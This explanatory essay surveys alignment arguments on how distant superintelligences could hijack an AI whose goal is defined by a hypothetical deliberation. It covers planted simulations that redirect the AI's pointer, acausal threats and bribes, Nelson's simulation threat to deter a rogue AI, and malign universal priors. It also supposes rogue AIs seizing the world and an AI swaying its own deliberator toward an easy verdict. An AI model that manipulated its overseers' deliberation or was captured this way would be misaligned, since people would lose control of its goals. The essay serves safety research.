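# How outside agents could sway a deliberation that defines an AI's values

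## Goals defined by a hypothetical deliberation, and who might interfere

Some proposals for making advanced AI safe don't give the AI a list of values. Instead, the designers describe certain people, the deliberators, and the conditions under which they would deliberate. The AI's goal is whatever the deliberators would conclude under those conditions, which makes it a deliberation-defined goal. The best-known version dates from 2004. Since about 2007, a smaller literature has developed on whether an outside agent could sway the conclusion. An outside agent is anyone other than the AI and the deliberators who wants a different conclusion. It is usually a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that is very far away and never sends Earth a message.

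The evidence on all sides consists almost entirely of arguments and formal proposals. Nobody has staged an attack by outside agents on such a deliberation, and a realistic test would need at least one superintelligence.

### Why not write the values down

Luke Muehlhauser and Helm start from a fear, common among researchers in the field, that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals. Any mistake in a written list of values would then be permanent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines programmers who train an AI to make humans smile and end up with one that covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

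More thoughtful lists have the same weakness. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, notes that the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to optimize for glorious deaths in battle. A modern team could do better by specifying "liberal democratic values", but it would probably want to adjust its definition after more discussion, and the AI might still be following the first draft a million years later. The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things that are good in themselves, starting with life, consciousness and activity, and the entry still describes his list as incomplete.

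Yudkowsky's alternative begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A respects his decision but leaves him with an empty box. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would have asked for if he had known the facts. Missing facts are the easy case, but people also lack time to think, haven't heard all the arguments and have desires they wish they didn't have. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, corrects for all of these across humanity. It is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, and it counts only to the extent that the corrected wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone's corrected wishes might include not being turned into paperclips but still differ on pizza toppings, so the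 AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

The wider approach is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarizes it as "specify a way to specify what we value". CEV is one such way. Paul Christiano proposed another in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), and he thought it was the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to a terrible outcome.

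Indirect normativity also has a political attraction, because people who disagree about an answer can often agree on a method. Arbital gives the example of two scientists, one convinced that an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other that it weighs 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants an AI built with the other's number, or with a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. Both might accept an AI that follows the rules of evidence and works the number out. Groups with different values could similarly agree to let a deliberation define an AI's values, most easily while nobody knows the outcome.

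If nobody knows the right answer in advance, a wrong one is hard to recognize. Letting the programmers inspect the output and reject what they dislike would help, but Arbital points out that this would bring back some of the temptation to take over the world that CEV is meant to remove. An outside agent who changed the answer might therefore face little review. Arbital describes CEV as far too hard for a first attempt and suggests it as the target for a project's second AI, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

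### A deliberation that nobody runs

The AI only has to reason about how the deliberation would end, without carrying it out. Similarly, we can tell that 7¹⁰⁰⁰ ends in 1 without multiplying it out, because it is a power of 7⁴, which is 2,401, and every power of 2,401 ends in 1.

Christiano gives the simplest formal version in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. Let U(w) stand for how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI looks for the action a that maximizes the expected value of U(w), given that it does a. It treats uncertainty about what the person would say like any other uncertainty, weighting each possible verdict by its probability. Christiano then has the person judge actions directly, so the deliberation can also settle how the AI should assign probabilities to worlds and what it means for an action to have consequences.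 The designers no longer have to answer these questions themselves, but tampering with the deliberation can have a larger effect because more depends on its outcome.

An AI may not be able to reason well about a process so long and so unlike anything it has observed. A million years of moral philosophy may not have a shortcut like the schoolchild's. An AI that found no shortcut might decide to run the whole process, which would use an enormous amount of computing power.

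### Ana in the sealed room

Suppose the designers choose a single deliberator, Ana, who sits in a sealed room for a day and answers questions at a keyboard. The AI receives the transcript and must maximize whatever Ana would endorse after a very long simulated deliberation that starts from that room, with a good library, plenty of computers and no deadline. Yudkowsky would object to the solitude, since he says CEV should not extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. Replacing Ana with a crowd would meet his objection, but outsiders could still interfere, and they would have more people to influence.

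Ana's case has a pointer, a process and a result. The pointer is the part of the definition that specifies which Ana and which room the designers mean. The process is everything that happens inside the simulation once it starts. The result is what Ana endorses at the end, which we can picture as a rule that scores every possible world.

An outside agent can attack the pointer because the AI cannot observe the room directly. The AI has to use a transcript, and whatever else it knows about the world, to infer who typed the answers. If someone elsewhere runs a simulation in which another Ana types the same answers word for word, the transcript fits her equally well. The AI may then wrongly choose the simulated Ana and base everything it does afterwards on her opinions.

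The process can still go wrong after it finds the right Ana. Over thousands of years she may come across an argument that wrecks her judgement, or start relying on a program she wrote but doesn't understand. She may also start to wonder how some distant mind would react to her verdict. Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's volition does not make it one. In his example, a programmer could give that label to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

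The AI never receives the deliberation's result and works from an estimate, so an attacker can succeed by shifting the estimate alone. In an example with invented numbers, the AI must decide whether to keep a valley as forest or fill it with computers. It estimates an 80% chance that Ana would end up scoring the forest 10 and the computers 0, and a 20% chance of the reverse. The forest has an expected score of 8 and the computers 2, so the forest stays. The AI then becomes 90% confident that its transcript came from a planted simulation, which an outside agent runs so that the pointer picks it out, and that the Ana inside it would score the computers 10 and the forest 0. The forest's expected score falls to 0.8 (a tenth of 8) and the computers' rises to 9.2 (a tenth of 2, plus nine tenths of 10). The AI now favors the computers, although the real Ana has not changed her mind.

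Yudkowsky included a safeguard against bad extrapolations. If the extrapolated wishes turn out too chaotic or contradictory, the AI should suspend itself, shut down or call a programmer rather than guess. This safeguard would detect a confused Ana but probably not a planted one, because her makers can give her opinions that are as clear and consistent as they like.

### Who would want to interfere, and how

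Outside agents have a clear motive to interfere if the AI is going to be powerful. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how an attacker could use a modest amount of computing to run simulations and gain control over everything the AI could ever reach. Even a small chance of success might justify using that much computing.

Three routes are open to such an agent:

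- It can copy and predict the process, running Ana's deliberation on its own machines to learn what sways her. If Ana suspects that such copies exist, she can no longer be sure whose computer she is running on.
- It can threaten or bribe the deliberators. No message has to arrive, so long as Ana works out for herself that the agent would punish one verdict or reward another.
- It can plant simulations, in such numbers or of such quality that the AI takes one of them for the real room.

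The AI itself is a separate danger. If it does well when Ana's verdict is easy to satisfy, it has a reason to sway her toward an easy verdict.

### Influence without contact

A distant agent has specific ways to influence the deliberation, though the idea can sound like magic. Planted simulations depend on how the AI chooses between explanations that fit its data equally well. Threats and bribes require two minds that can reason about each other.

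A simplicity prior gives more starting probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. For example, if an oven, a microwave and a radio are all blinking 12:00, a power cut is a shorter explanation than three separate faults, which most people wouldn't consider. The mathematical version measures length in bits and halves the starting weight for every extra bit, so a hypothesis whose description is ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. Applying this rule to all computer programs gives the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior.

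Evidence normally corrects a bad start. A neighbour whose lights stayed on all day would count against the power cut. For Ana's room this correction may never come, because "a woman typed this on Earth" and "a woman typed this inside somebody's simulation" predict exactly the same transcript. The starting weights then decide the matter, together with the number of simulations the AI believes in. (The worry about malign priors, in which hypotheses containing agents who want to mislead the predictor carry much of the weight, grows from the same root.)

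Acausal influence is influence without any signal, which works because one party predicts or models what the other would do. Suppose two old friends lose each other in a street market and both their phones are dead. Each walks to the fountain because each knows the other will think of it. Each friend's habits influenced where the other went, even though they exchanged no messages. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes an extreme case in which two players must each choose whether to cooperate, and each holds a perfect copy of the other's brain. They can reach a deal without trust or communication because each bargains with a model of the other. Such a deal is called acausal trade.

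The friends at the market have known each other for years, though, and the players have perfect copies. A distant superintelligence might model Ana well, but she would have to work out from first principles which distant minds exist, what they want and how they would respond to her verdict. If she can only guess vaguely at any of these, she has little reason to fear them. People disagree about how much a very long deliberation would improve her guess.

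Logical decision theory gives the distant agent a reason to interfere. In this family of theories, an agent chooses as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of that choice. Suppose a cook at a diner starts a regular customer's lunch before she arrives. She likes fish, but one day she finds yesterday's stew on the counter. If she would eat the stew because it is already hot, a cook who knows her well will keep serving her leftovers. A follower of logical decision theory would send it back, even if that means going hungry that day, because a cook who expects her to refuse stew will make fish.

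The same reasoning applies to an attacker who will never see Earth. Building a million copies of Ana's room has no causal effect on Earth. But if the AI can predict whether a distant superintelligence would build them, a superintelligence that follows logical decision theory will treat its decision as also determining the AI's prediction. It builds the rooms, the AI expects it to, and the AI's beliefs about its own transcript shift. When it comes to threats, Ana's position is closer to the customer's. If she would reliably refuse to give in, an agent that predicts her correctly gains nothing by threatening her.

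All of this requires the target to think about distant minds in some detail. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* therefore recommends building the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. That might be feasible for a system with a narrow job, but it is much harder for Ana, who has no deadline and must consider everything that might bear on her verdict.

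## How outside simulation was first seen as a threat, 2007 to 2016

The idea of swaying an AI by simulating it began as a plan to protect people. In August 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to restrain an AI that had already escaped human control, in a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. On Arbital, Yudkowsky later credited Nelson with an early, less general version of the attack on pointers.

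### A promise to a rogue AI

Nelson imagined two futures for the year 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware. Nelson supposed that people in 2007 could not make the good future more likely, and asked whether they could still do anything about the bad one.

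He suggested that people publicly promise that, if the friendly AI arrives, they will ask it to build the rogue AI they avoided and show that AI everything it would have seen in the other future. The simulated rogue eventually has to decide whether to destroy humanity. If it tries, its makers switch it off before it finishes calculating. If it holds back, they let it finish. A real rogue AI would find the promise on the internet and realize that it couldn't tell whether it was real or simulated, so it might hold back too.

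Nelson worked out the details that autumn in a series of blog posts ending with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). One post turns the plan into a puzzle about two engineers, Alice and Bob, who both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every program that could explain its observations and acts to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody else knows which engineer would succeed, and a coin toss decides who gets the job.

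Left to itself, Bob's AIXI would take over the world, have robots hold down its reward button forever and lock up or kill anyone who might interfere. Nelson scores this outcome as 1 for AIXI. If it instead secured the button and otherwise let people live as they like, it would lose very little, so he scores that outcome as 0.999. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will simulate an AIXI with exactly the inputs Bob's would have had, and will cut off the simulated AIXI's reward unless it leaves people alone.

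Let p be the probability that AIXI gives to being Alice's simulation. Taking everything earns it 1 if it is real and nothing if it is simulated, so the expected reward is 1 − p. Leaving people alone earns 0.999 in both cases. AIXI therefore does better by behaving well as soon as p is greater than 0.001. It can be 99.8% sure that it is in the real world and still give in. (In description lengths, the simulated explanation can be about ten bits longer than the real one before the threat stops working.)

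The threat is so effective because AIXI gives up very little reward by behaving well. If sparing people meant losing half of its reward, AIXI would comply only if it thought it was more likely than not in a simulation.

AIXI also has to be able to predict what its simulators will do. Nelson used a limited version of AIXI that expects zero reward forever from any situation it can't compute. If Alice's friendly AI were too complicated to predict, AIXI would expect no reward from being simulated and would act as though it were real. This result depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, zero would be the best possible reward, and the same agent would seek out situations it couldn't compute.

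Whether the rogue AI behaves well also depends on its goal. AIXI's reward has a ceiling, but *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also considers an AI whose satisfaction rises in direct proportion to the number of paperclips it makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this AI is 99% sure it is in a simulation, where it would get a million paperclips for behaving well and none for behaving badly. In the real world it could make a billion billion paperclips, but it would give up a thousandth of them by behaving well. Good behaviour therefore gains it an expected 990,000 paperclips in the simulation and loses it an expected 10 trillion in the real world, so it misbehaves. If its satisfaction levelled off at around a million paperclips, it would behave well, because doing so would lose it almost no satisfaction in the real world.

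Readers of Nelson's proposal raised other difficulties. Some rogue AIs wouldn't count simulated paperclips as paperclips, so nobody could reward them inside a simulation. A convincing simulation of the world might also take too much computing power. A cruder one could convince an AI that has never seen reality and doesn't know how much detail to expect, though a very intelligent AI might notice inconsistencies. A rogue AI might also rewrite itself before looking at the outside world, so that it could never understand such threats. If the simulators punish AIs that do this as well, under Nelson's scores the rewrite is worthwhile only for an AI that is already more than 99.9% sure it is real.

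The philosopher Adam Elga had considered a human version in 2004. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a distant base when he learns that the planet's defenders have made a perfect duplicate of him, in surroundings that look just like his own. They will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate, but admits to being "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson doubted that Elga would give in, and admitted that he and his readers wouldn't either. He was interested in whether an AI might take seriously an argument that people dismiss.

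### The same trick in other hands

Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of working, though perhaps enough to justify trying it given the stakes. In December 2007 he listed the ways it could fail:

- The AI might destroy the world before it gets around to thinking about simulations.
- Its reasoning might fall short of the ideal in a way that makes it reject the idea.
- Its builders, sure that their own world is real, might give it a fixed assumption that it is not in a simulation.
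- An AI that came about through evolution might acquire the same assumption because it was useful.
- The AI might decide to create a large number of simulated copies of itself.
- Its goal might refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a refusal to let anyone manipulate it through rewards and punishments.

Several of these failures would help us if a hostile superintelligence ran the simulations and our own AI were the target. Our AI would be harder to mislead about Ana if it always assumed it was real, or if its goal mentioned only an Ana outside any simulation. In the second case, it would still have to work out which Ana that is.

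Nelson called the first four kinds of AI irrational because AIs in their position would do better on average if they accepted that they might be in a simulation. But that average includes all the simulated AIs. People on Earth mainly need the AI on Earth to do well, so an AI that ignores simulators might be better for them even if most of its copies do worse as a result.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term anthropic capture for this kind of influence over an AI, in which the AI suspects that it lives in a simulation and tries to please whoever might be running it, even if no simulator exists. Like Nelson, Bostrom treated it as a possible way to control a dangerous AI. His Hail Mary proposal also seeks help from distant minds, by pointing an AI at the values of superintelligences elsewhere. Other simulators might be less helpful. Besides rewarding or punishing an AI for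 pursuing its existing goal, they could change what it takes that goal to be if part of the goal's definition depends on where the AI thinks it is.

### The shortest program that answers like Ana

Christiano described a danger of this kind before he published his own deliberation-defined goal. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) looked at attempts to define a human mathematically. Many of them start with a record of a person's behavior and define the person as the shortest program that would have produced it.

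Suppose the designers record 10,000 of Ana's answers and look for the shortest program that gives all of them, hoping to get a compact model of her mind. If the laws of physics are simple, a program that generates the entire universe and then specifies where in it to find the answers might be shorter than such a model. That program isn't a model of Ana in particular. Its next answer is whatever appears at the specified location, and anyone who controls that location can change the answer.

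The place might be inside a computer, where a much more powerful agent could be simulating a woman who gives the same 10,000 answers. The shortest program might lead to her. Because the agent runs the simulation, it can find out what she will say next, or alter her surroundings to make her say something else without her noticing. If it waits until answer 10,001 to interfere, her earlier answers will still match the designers' record. This is a serious weakness in a goal defined by deliberation, because the whole deliberation takes place after the record ends.

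Christiano's final hazard involves an agent that follows timeless decision theory, an early member of the logical decision theory family. Without anyone contacting it, such an agent could work out that someone was trying to specify a human by simplicity, and then influence the answers. Christiano thought that a different measure of simplicity, or a more specific model of computation, might fix individual problems, but he saw no ready solution for all of them.

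Four months later, in April 2012, Christiano published his formalization of indirect normativity, which used this type of pointer. The designers put a person in a box, record everything that goes in and comes out, and use what Christiano called "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior" in a reply in *What is paul-boxing?*. The model then deliberates in a simulated environment with powerful computers. Ana's sealed room follows the same plan. Bostrom called the arrangement the "crypt".

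A common worry about this pointer was that minds are fragile, so a small mistake in the model of Ana might soon make it produce nonsense. Christiano thought that fragility would make her easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model would make bad predictions and a few more observations would rule it out. That is a good answer to accidental mistakes, but more observations would not rule out a planted simulation, which gives exactly the right answers for as long as anyone is recording.

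The attacker has to know those answers, though no signal from Earth ever reaches it. In principle it could simulate one possible history after another until it found a woman typing in a sealed room, or run a huge number of likely transcripts and hope that one matched. Either method would take far more computing than simulating an AI whose situation was easy to guess. A long and unpredictable record therefore gives some protection, at least against agents with limited resources.

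In the discussion that followed the 2012 post, Christiano also raised a concern about an AI that uses the universal prior to work out what kind of world it is in. The AI might decide that it was living in a simulation whose makers had perverse motives, and then draw very different conclusions from everything it observed. Christiano expected a well-formulated decision theory to avoid this, but thought the problem needed more work.

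Christiano later decided that the box had never really been necessary and that other methods had mostly replaced it. In *What is paul-boxing?* he preferred a looser instruction, such as telling the AI to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes. This doesn't require an exact model of anybody's brain, but the AI still has to know which people to ask, and it can only learn about them through its senses.

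### From distant minds to the keyboard

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital covers these looser instructions too, because it applies to any AI whose goal refers to the causes of what it senses. The page was online by June 2015, and he and others last edited it in March 2016. Its main example is an AI told to "do what I mean", which has to identify its programmers, model them and act on what they wanted. The AI's sensors register keystrokes, but its goal refers to whoever pressed the keys.

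The attack then takes five steps:

1. The AI thinks about superintelligences in other parts of the universe and tries to predict what they would do.
2. It concludes that one of them would run many copies of AIs like itself, none of which could tell by introspection that they were copies.
3. Since most of the AIs in its position are copies, it decides that it is probably one of them.
4. A copy's keystrokes come from whatever the simulator has put at the other end of the keyboard, so the AI takes "my programmers" to mean the simulator's creations.
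5. It does what those creations want.

The superintelligence uses the copies only to influence the original AI on Earth, which has the same evidence, reasons in the same way and ends up serving the same invented programmers. Yudkowsky points out that the direct damage comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, since the superintelligence never touches anything on Earth. A chess program is safe from the attack because it can't think about superintelligences.

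Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold. One is that the AI uses naturalized induction or something similar, meaning it treats itself as a physical part of the world it is trying to understand. It then has to work out where in the world it is, which could possibly be inside somebody's computer. It doesn't need to use the universal prior, because any agent with good evidence that a powerful mind is running copies of it has reason to wonder whether it is one of those copies.

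The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to follow logical decision theory and to care about what happens in our part of the universe. A superintelligence that cared only about its own galaxy would have no reason to run copies of an Earth-based AI. Neither would one that didn't follow logical decision theory, because the copies have no causal effect here.

Finally, someone must be able to change the AI's goal by changing its beliefs about its surroundings. This condition is the main difference from Nelson's plan. Bob's AIXI wants its reward whether it is real or simulated, so simulators can bribe it but can't give it a new goal. An AI that wants to follow Ana's verdict will follow a planted Ana without a bribe, because it thinks she is the person its goal refers to. A simulator therefore doesn't need the AI's satisfaction to level off. Any goal defined by a deliberation meets this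 condition if the AI has to work out from its evidence who the deliberators are.

In the attack described on Arbital, the attacker could gain our entire future light cone, the region of space and time that anything leaving Earth could still reach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that running the copies uses resources worth one billionth as much to the attacker as the light cone. The attacker should then run them if they have a better than one in a billion chance of winning it the light cone. Yudkowsky thinks the copies would need extremely little computing power, since they only have to match an AI that hasn't yet improved itself into a superintelligence.

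The attacker would need even fewer resources if it could persuade the AI that the copies exist without running any. This only works if the AI's model of the attacker is poor. An AI that can tell a real plan from a bluff won't believe in copies that nobody intends to make, so a serious attacker has to make them. Better insight into distant minds therefore protects the AI from bluffs, but it also makes attackers more likely to run real copies.

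Yudkowsky limits his advice against letting an AI think about distant superintelligences to AIs "short of a full-scale autonomous Sovereign". A Sovereign acts in the world on its own judgement, and is the kind of AI that would follow humanity's extrapolated wishes. So the advice doesn't cover the AIs that most need a goal defined by deliberation. Even a limited AI might be hard to keep off the subject. Arbital's page on modeling distant superintelligences acknowledges that an AI that wondered why we haven't seen any aliens would naturally start to think about alien civilizations. A commenter on the page about coerced environments goes further, calling it futile to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people have already thought of.

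Yudkowsky also hopes for alarms that would sound when an AI begins to imagine a superintelligence trying to hack it. His most concrete suggestion is a check in which people on Earth press a switch wired directly to one of the AI's sensors. The AI would register the signal no matter who it thought was pressing the switch, and no distant agent could prevent that.

In the earlier example, such a switch might stop an AI that was about to fill the valley with computers. But the AI couldn't learn from the switch what Ana would have concluded, because nobody runs her deliberation and so there is no result to send to a sensor.

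### A million copies at one percent

How strongly the AI believes it is a copy depends partly on how it counts copies. Suppose it gives a 1% chance that someone is running a million copies of it, each with a planted Ana who has typed the same transcript, and a 99% chance that there are no copies. In both cases, there is one AI on Earth.

The AI could count observers across all possible worlds, giving each AI the weight of the world it lives in. The copies then have a total weight of 10,000 (1% of a million), and the AI on Earth has a total weight of 1 (0.99 from the world without copies plus 0.01 from the world with them). The probability of being a copy is 10,000 divided by 10,001, or about 99.99%.

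It could also weight the worlds first and then divide each world's share among the AIs inside it. The world with copies gets 1% in total, however many AIs it contains. Nearly all of that 1% goes to the copies, so the probability of being one is just under 1%. Elga's reasoning about Dr. Evil supports the second step, because it gives equal weight to people in the same possible world who can't tell which of them they are. It doesn't give a world more weight for having more people in it.

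In the valley example, the forest has an expected score of 8 and the computers 2 if the transcript comes from the real Ana, against 0 and 10 if it comes from a planted one. The two ways of counting lead to opposite decisions:

| How the AI counts | Chance that its Ana is planted | Expected score of the forest | Expected score of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers across all worlds | 99.99% | 0.0008 | 9.9992 |
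| Worlds first, then observers | 1% | 7.92 | 2.08 |

The computers overtake the forest when the chance of a planted Ana goes above 37.5%. If the AI counts observers across worlds, and the chance that the copies exist is still 1%, an attacker needs just over 60 copies to reach that point, rather than a million. The computers can still overtake the forest if the AI is far more sceptical. A one in a million chance that someone is running a million copies gives the copies the same total weight as the AI on Earth, so the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that its Ana is planted.

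If the AI weights worlds first, an attacker gains almost nothing from extra copies, because even a billion of them would share the same 1% probability. But this protects the forest only while the AI doubts that anyone is running copies. If it studies distant superintelligences and becomes 90% sure that one of them is running copies, it will put the chance of a planted Ana at about 90% even with this method. Yudkowsky's argument about the resources needed and the prize is meant to show why the AI might become that sure.

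Competition between attackers wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the AI counts observers across worlds, and half of the planted Anas want computers while the other half want a quarry. The computers and the quarry each have an expected score of about 5, and the forest's score is still close to zero. People disagree about whether an AI should count copies or weigh each hypothesis by the length of its description, and the two methods can give quite different answers.

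### Would the AI notice its mistake?

Yudkowsky first named the attack "Christiano's Hack". In a comment under the Arbital page, Christiano asked him to change the name, saying that several other people had probably seen the problem earlier. Christiano supported thinking about strange failures in general, but he didn't think this one deserved much attention yet. He sympathized with AI researchers who found it a distraction from more ordinary problems.

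A commenter on Arbital's page on modeling distant superintelligences was harsher, arguing that claims that sound crazy need stronger support than this, or AI researchers will start to dismiss safety concerns that sound crazy but are real. The commenter also thought that any AI with enough computing power to simulate a hostile superintelligence would already be reasoning about its own thinking, and would need to judge its own robustness correctly anyway. The person who replied conceded that this wasn't a good topic for people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously, but defended the concern for an AI with a lot of computing power and deliberately limited goals. Such an AI would use only a fraction of its ability, while a hostile mind it modeled might be smaller but have no such limits.

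Christiano (2015) argued in *We can imagine two regimes* that the damage from the attack depends on how many mistakes the AI makes before it learns. For example, an AI that runs a greenhouse might suspect that simulators would show its copies a hard frost tonight, and so turn up the heating. No frost comes, the tomatoes wilt, and somebody corrects the AI.

In what Christiano calls the weak regime, the AI makes only a few mistakes of this sort, and people can limit the total damage by correcting them. He still considers this regime difficult, because a few errors can be enough for a disaster. Every prediction system could make the same mistake at once. For example, an AI could overheat all the greenhouses in a country on one night, and the heating would stay on until a person stepped in. Christiano adds that designers also have to guard against such failures for more ordinary reasons.

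In the strong regime, the AI is extremely sure that it is in a simulation, say 99.999%, and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano says this would be very dire but attributes it to a failure of learning. A competent AI should have learned the general lesson that it isn't in a simulation by the hundredth time the frost fails to arrive.

Christiano also rejects the way of counting that leads to such extreme confidence. It uses a uniform prior over observers, which gives every copy the same weight as the original, and he regards this as a critical failure of learning. AIXI instead considers every possible predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument. A predictor that ignores simulators keeps its starting weight even if an attacker makes another billion copies, which limits how confident AIXI can become. Christiano accepts that people could argue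 over whether AIXI would give 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but he hopes they can agree it would be lower than a figure with a long row of nines.

His argument makes the most extreme cases less likely, but 50% would still be enough to lose the forest. The AI needs to stay below 37.5% there, and it might need to stay much lower if the planted Ana claimed that far more was at stake.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI might not be making an error. If the AI could be hacked only when it correctly predicted that distant superintelligences were running millions of copies of it, he expected them to run those copies. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail, because the attackers can make the belief true. The designers would need an AI that stays safe even when a million indistinguishable copies of it really exist.

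With a million copies and one original, the rule "assume that you are a copy" is right for a million of the 1,000,001 AIs that follow it. If their simulators send a frost, those copies are right to turn up the heating. The original AI, on Earth, follows the same rule and overheats its greenhouse every time. Nelson judged an AI's rationality by how AIs in its position would do on average, and by that standard the rule looks sensible. Christiano thinks that calling these beliefs true or false assumes too much philosophy. He wants the AI to learn from its failed predictions, which only the AI on Earth has.

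The disagreement lasted well beyond Arbital. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes its author's partial move toward Christiano's view. The author used to think that if an ideal reasoner expects simulators to interfere, people should expect it too, and there has been no attack.

Learning from mistakes also helps less with Ana than with frost. A simulator that wants the AI to follow the wrong Ana can make the simulation match Earth in every detail the AI can check, including the weather, until the AI has acted on her verdict. Until then, the AI's predictions come true whether it is on Earth or in the simulation, so it never gets the hundred failed predictions that were supposed to show it where it is.

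## How a predictor can be captured by agents inside its own hypotheses, 2016 to 2023

Attackers who rely on copies may have to outnumber the original AI, but in 2016 Christiano described attackers who don't need to outnumber anyone. They exist inside the hypotheses that a predictor uses to explain its data, and they gain influence because some of those hypotheses are very short. An AI that estimates Ana's verdict is making a prediction, so the argument matters for her too if the AI predicts in roughly the way Christiano had in mind.

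### Predicting with every program at once

Suppose a predictor has read a string of bits x, perhaps from a camera or a keyboard, and has to give a probability for the next bit. Under the universal prior, the total weight of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and L(p) is the length of p in bits. (No program in the language is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

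In a simplified example, only two programs produce the string 0101. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If the next bit is 1, the repeating program drops out of the sum.

Program lengths depend on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites two reassuring theorems. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for a string by no more than a constant. And if some program generates the whole sequence, the number of wrong predictions can't exceed a multiple of that program's length. But the second theorem doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so a predictor could be right for years and then get a crucial answer wrong.

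### Life inside a short program

Some of the programs in the sum compute entire universes. Christiano thought that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a fixed table of instructions, might need only two to four internal states to produce a physics rich enough for life. If such a universe runs for long enough, living things may evolve, spread and take control of most of it. To make predictions, the program also needs a rule for reading bits out of the universe, such as reporting the state of one location at regular intervals.

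The inhabitants might eventually work out that their physics is very simple. They would then know that a universal predictor somewhere else gives weight to the program that computes them, and that they could change its predictions by controlling the part of their world that the program reads. They can't see the rule that selects this part, but they can work out which rules are simplest and write to several likely places at once.

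They would also need to know what to write. To find out, they could simulate other universes and look for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a later critique, quotes Christiano's name for the first stage of the plan, "getting our foot in the door". At this stage the inhabitants have to reproduce everything the predictor has already observed, or their program drops out of the sum. In Ana's case they would simulate Earth, find her 10,000 answers, write them out correctly and then add a 10,001st answer of their own. We call these inhabitants captors, and the program that computes them a captured program.

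Most civilizations might have no interest in doing this, but Christiano replied that if one in a thousand would, the explanation gets only about ten bits longer.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restated the argument with an analogy from programming. In a hypothetical version of Python, you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as ordinary Python code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to type exec the slow way and put the real program in quotes. If the new language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, a simple universe full of intelligent life could be a short but dangerous route to Ana's answers.

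Xu points out that a program which makes correct predictions and then starts making deceptive ones needs no extra instructions for the switch, so the switch doesn't make it longer than a program which stays correct. The program contains a physics and a reading rule, and the captors come up with the deception themselves.

### What each explanation costs in bits

Suppose the predictor has to choose between two programs that both fit Ana's 10,000 answers. The honest program computes our universe and reads what she types. The captured program computes a simpler universe whose inhabitants copy her record. All of these numbers are invented:

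| What the program has to specify | Honest program | Captured program |
|---|---|---|
| The laws and starting state of its universe | 100 bits | 80 bits |
| Where to read | 320 bits | 170 bits |
| How to turn what is there into bits | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| That the inhabitants decide to interfere | none | 30 bits |
| Which record they copy | none | 130 bits |
| Total | 450 bits | 430 bits |

The captured program is 20 bits shorter, so it has 2²⁰ times the weight, or about a million times. In general, a program that is k bits shorter has 2^k times the weight. Ana's record doesn't reduce that factor, because both programs predict every answer in it.

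The captured program could be 0.7 bits longer than the honest one and still pass the 37.5% threshold at which the computers overtake the forest in the earlier example.

The honest program uses 320 bits to specify a location because it has to find one keyboard in a whole universe, and physics doesn't single out that keyboard. The captors can choose a more conspicuous place to write, but they also have to select Ana's record from everything they could copy. If they had to select it the way the honest program does, that would take the full 450 bits. The captured program would then be 750 bits long, and the honest program would win easily.

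In the table the selection takes only 130 bits, because the captors don't care about most records. They want records that guide important decisions, made by people using a programming language in which the captors' universe has a short description. Ana's record is a much larger share of these records than of all possible records. This saving, 320 bits in the example, is the anthropic update.

The honest program gets no such advantage. If the keyboard that determines an AI's goal is as hard to locate as a keyboard in an abandoned office, the formula gives them the same weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* connects this to a gap in the theory, which is that Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that it runs on a computer, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe.

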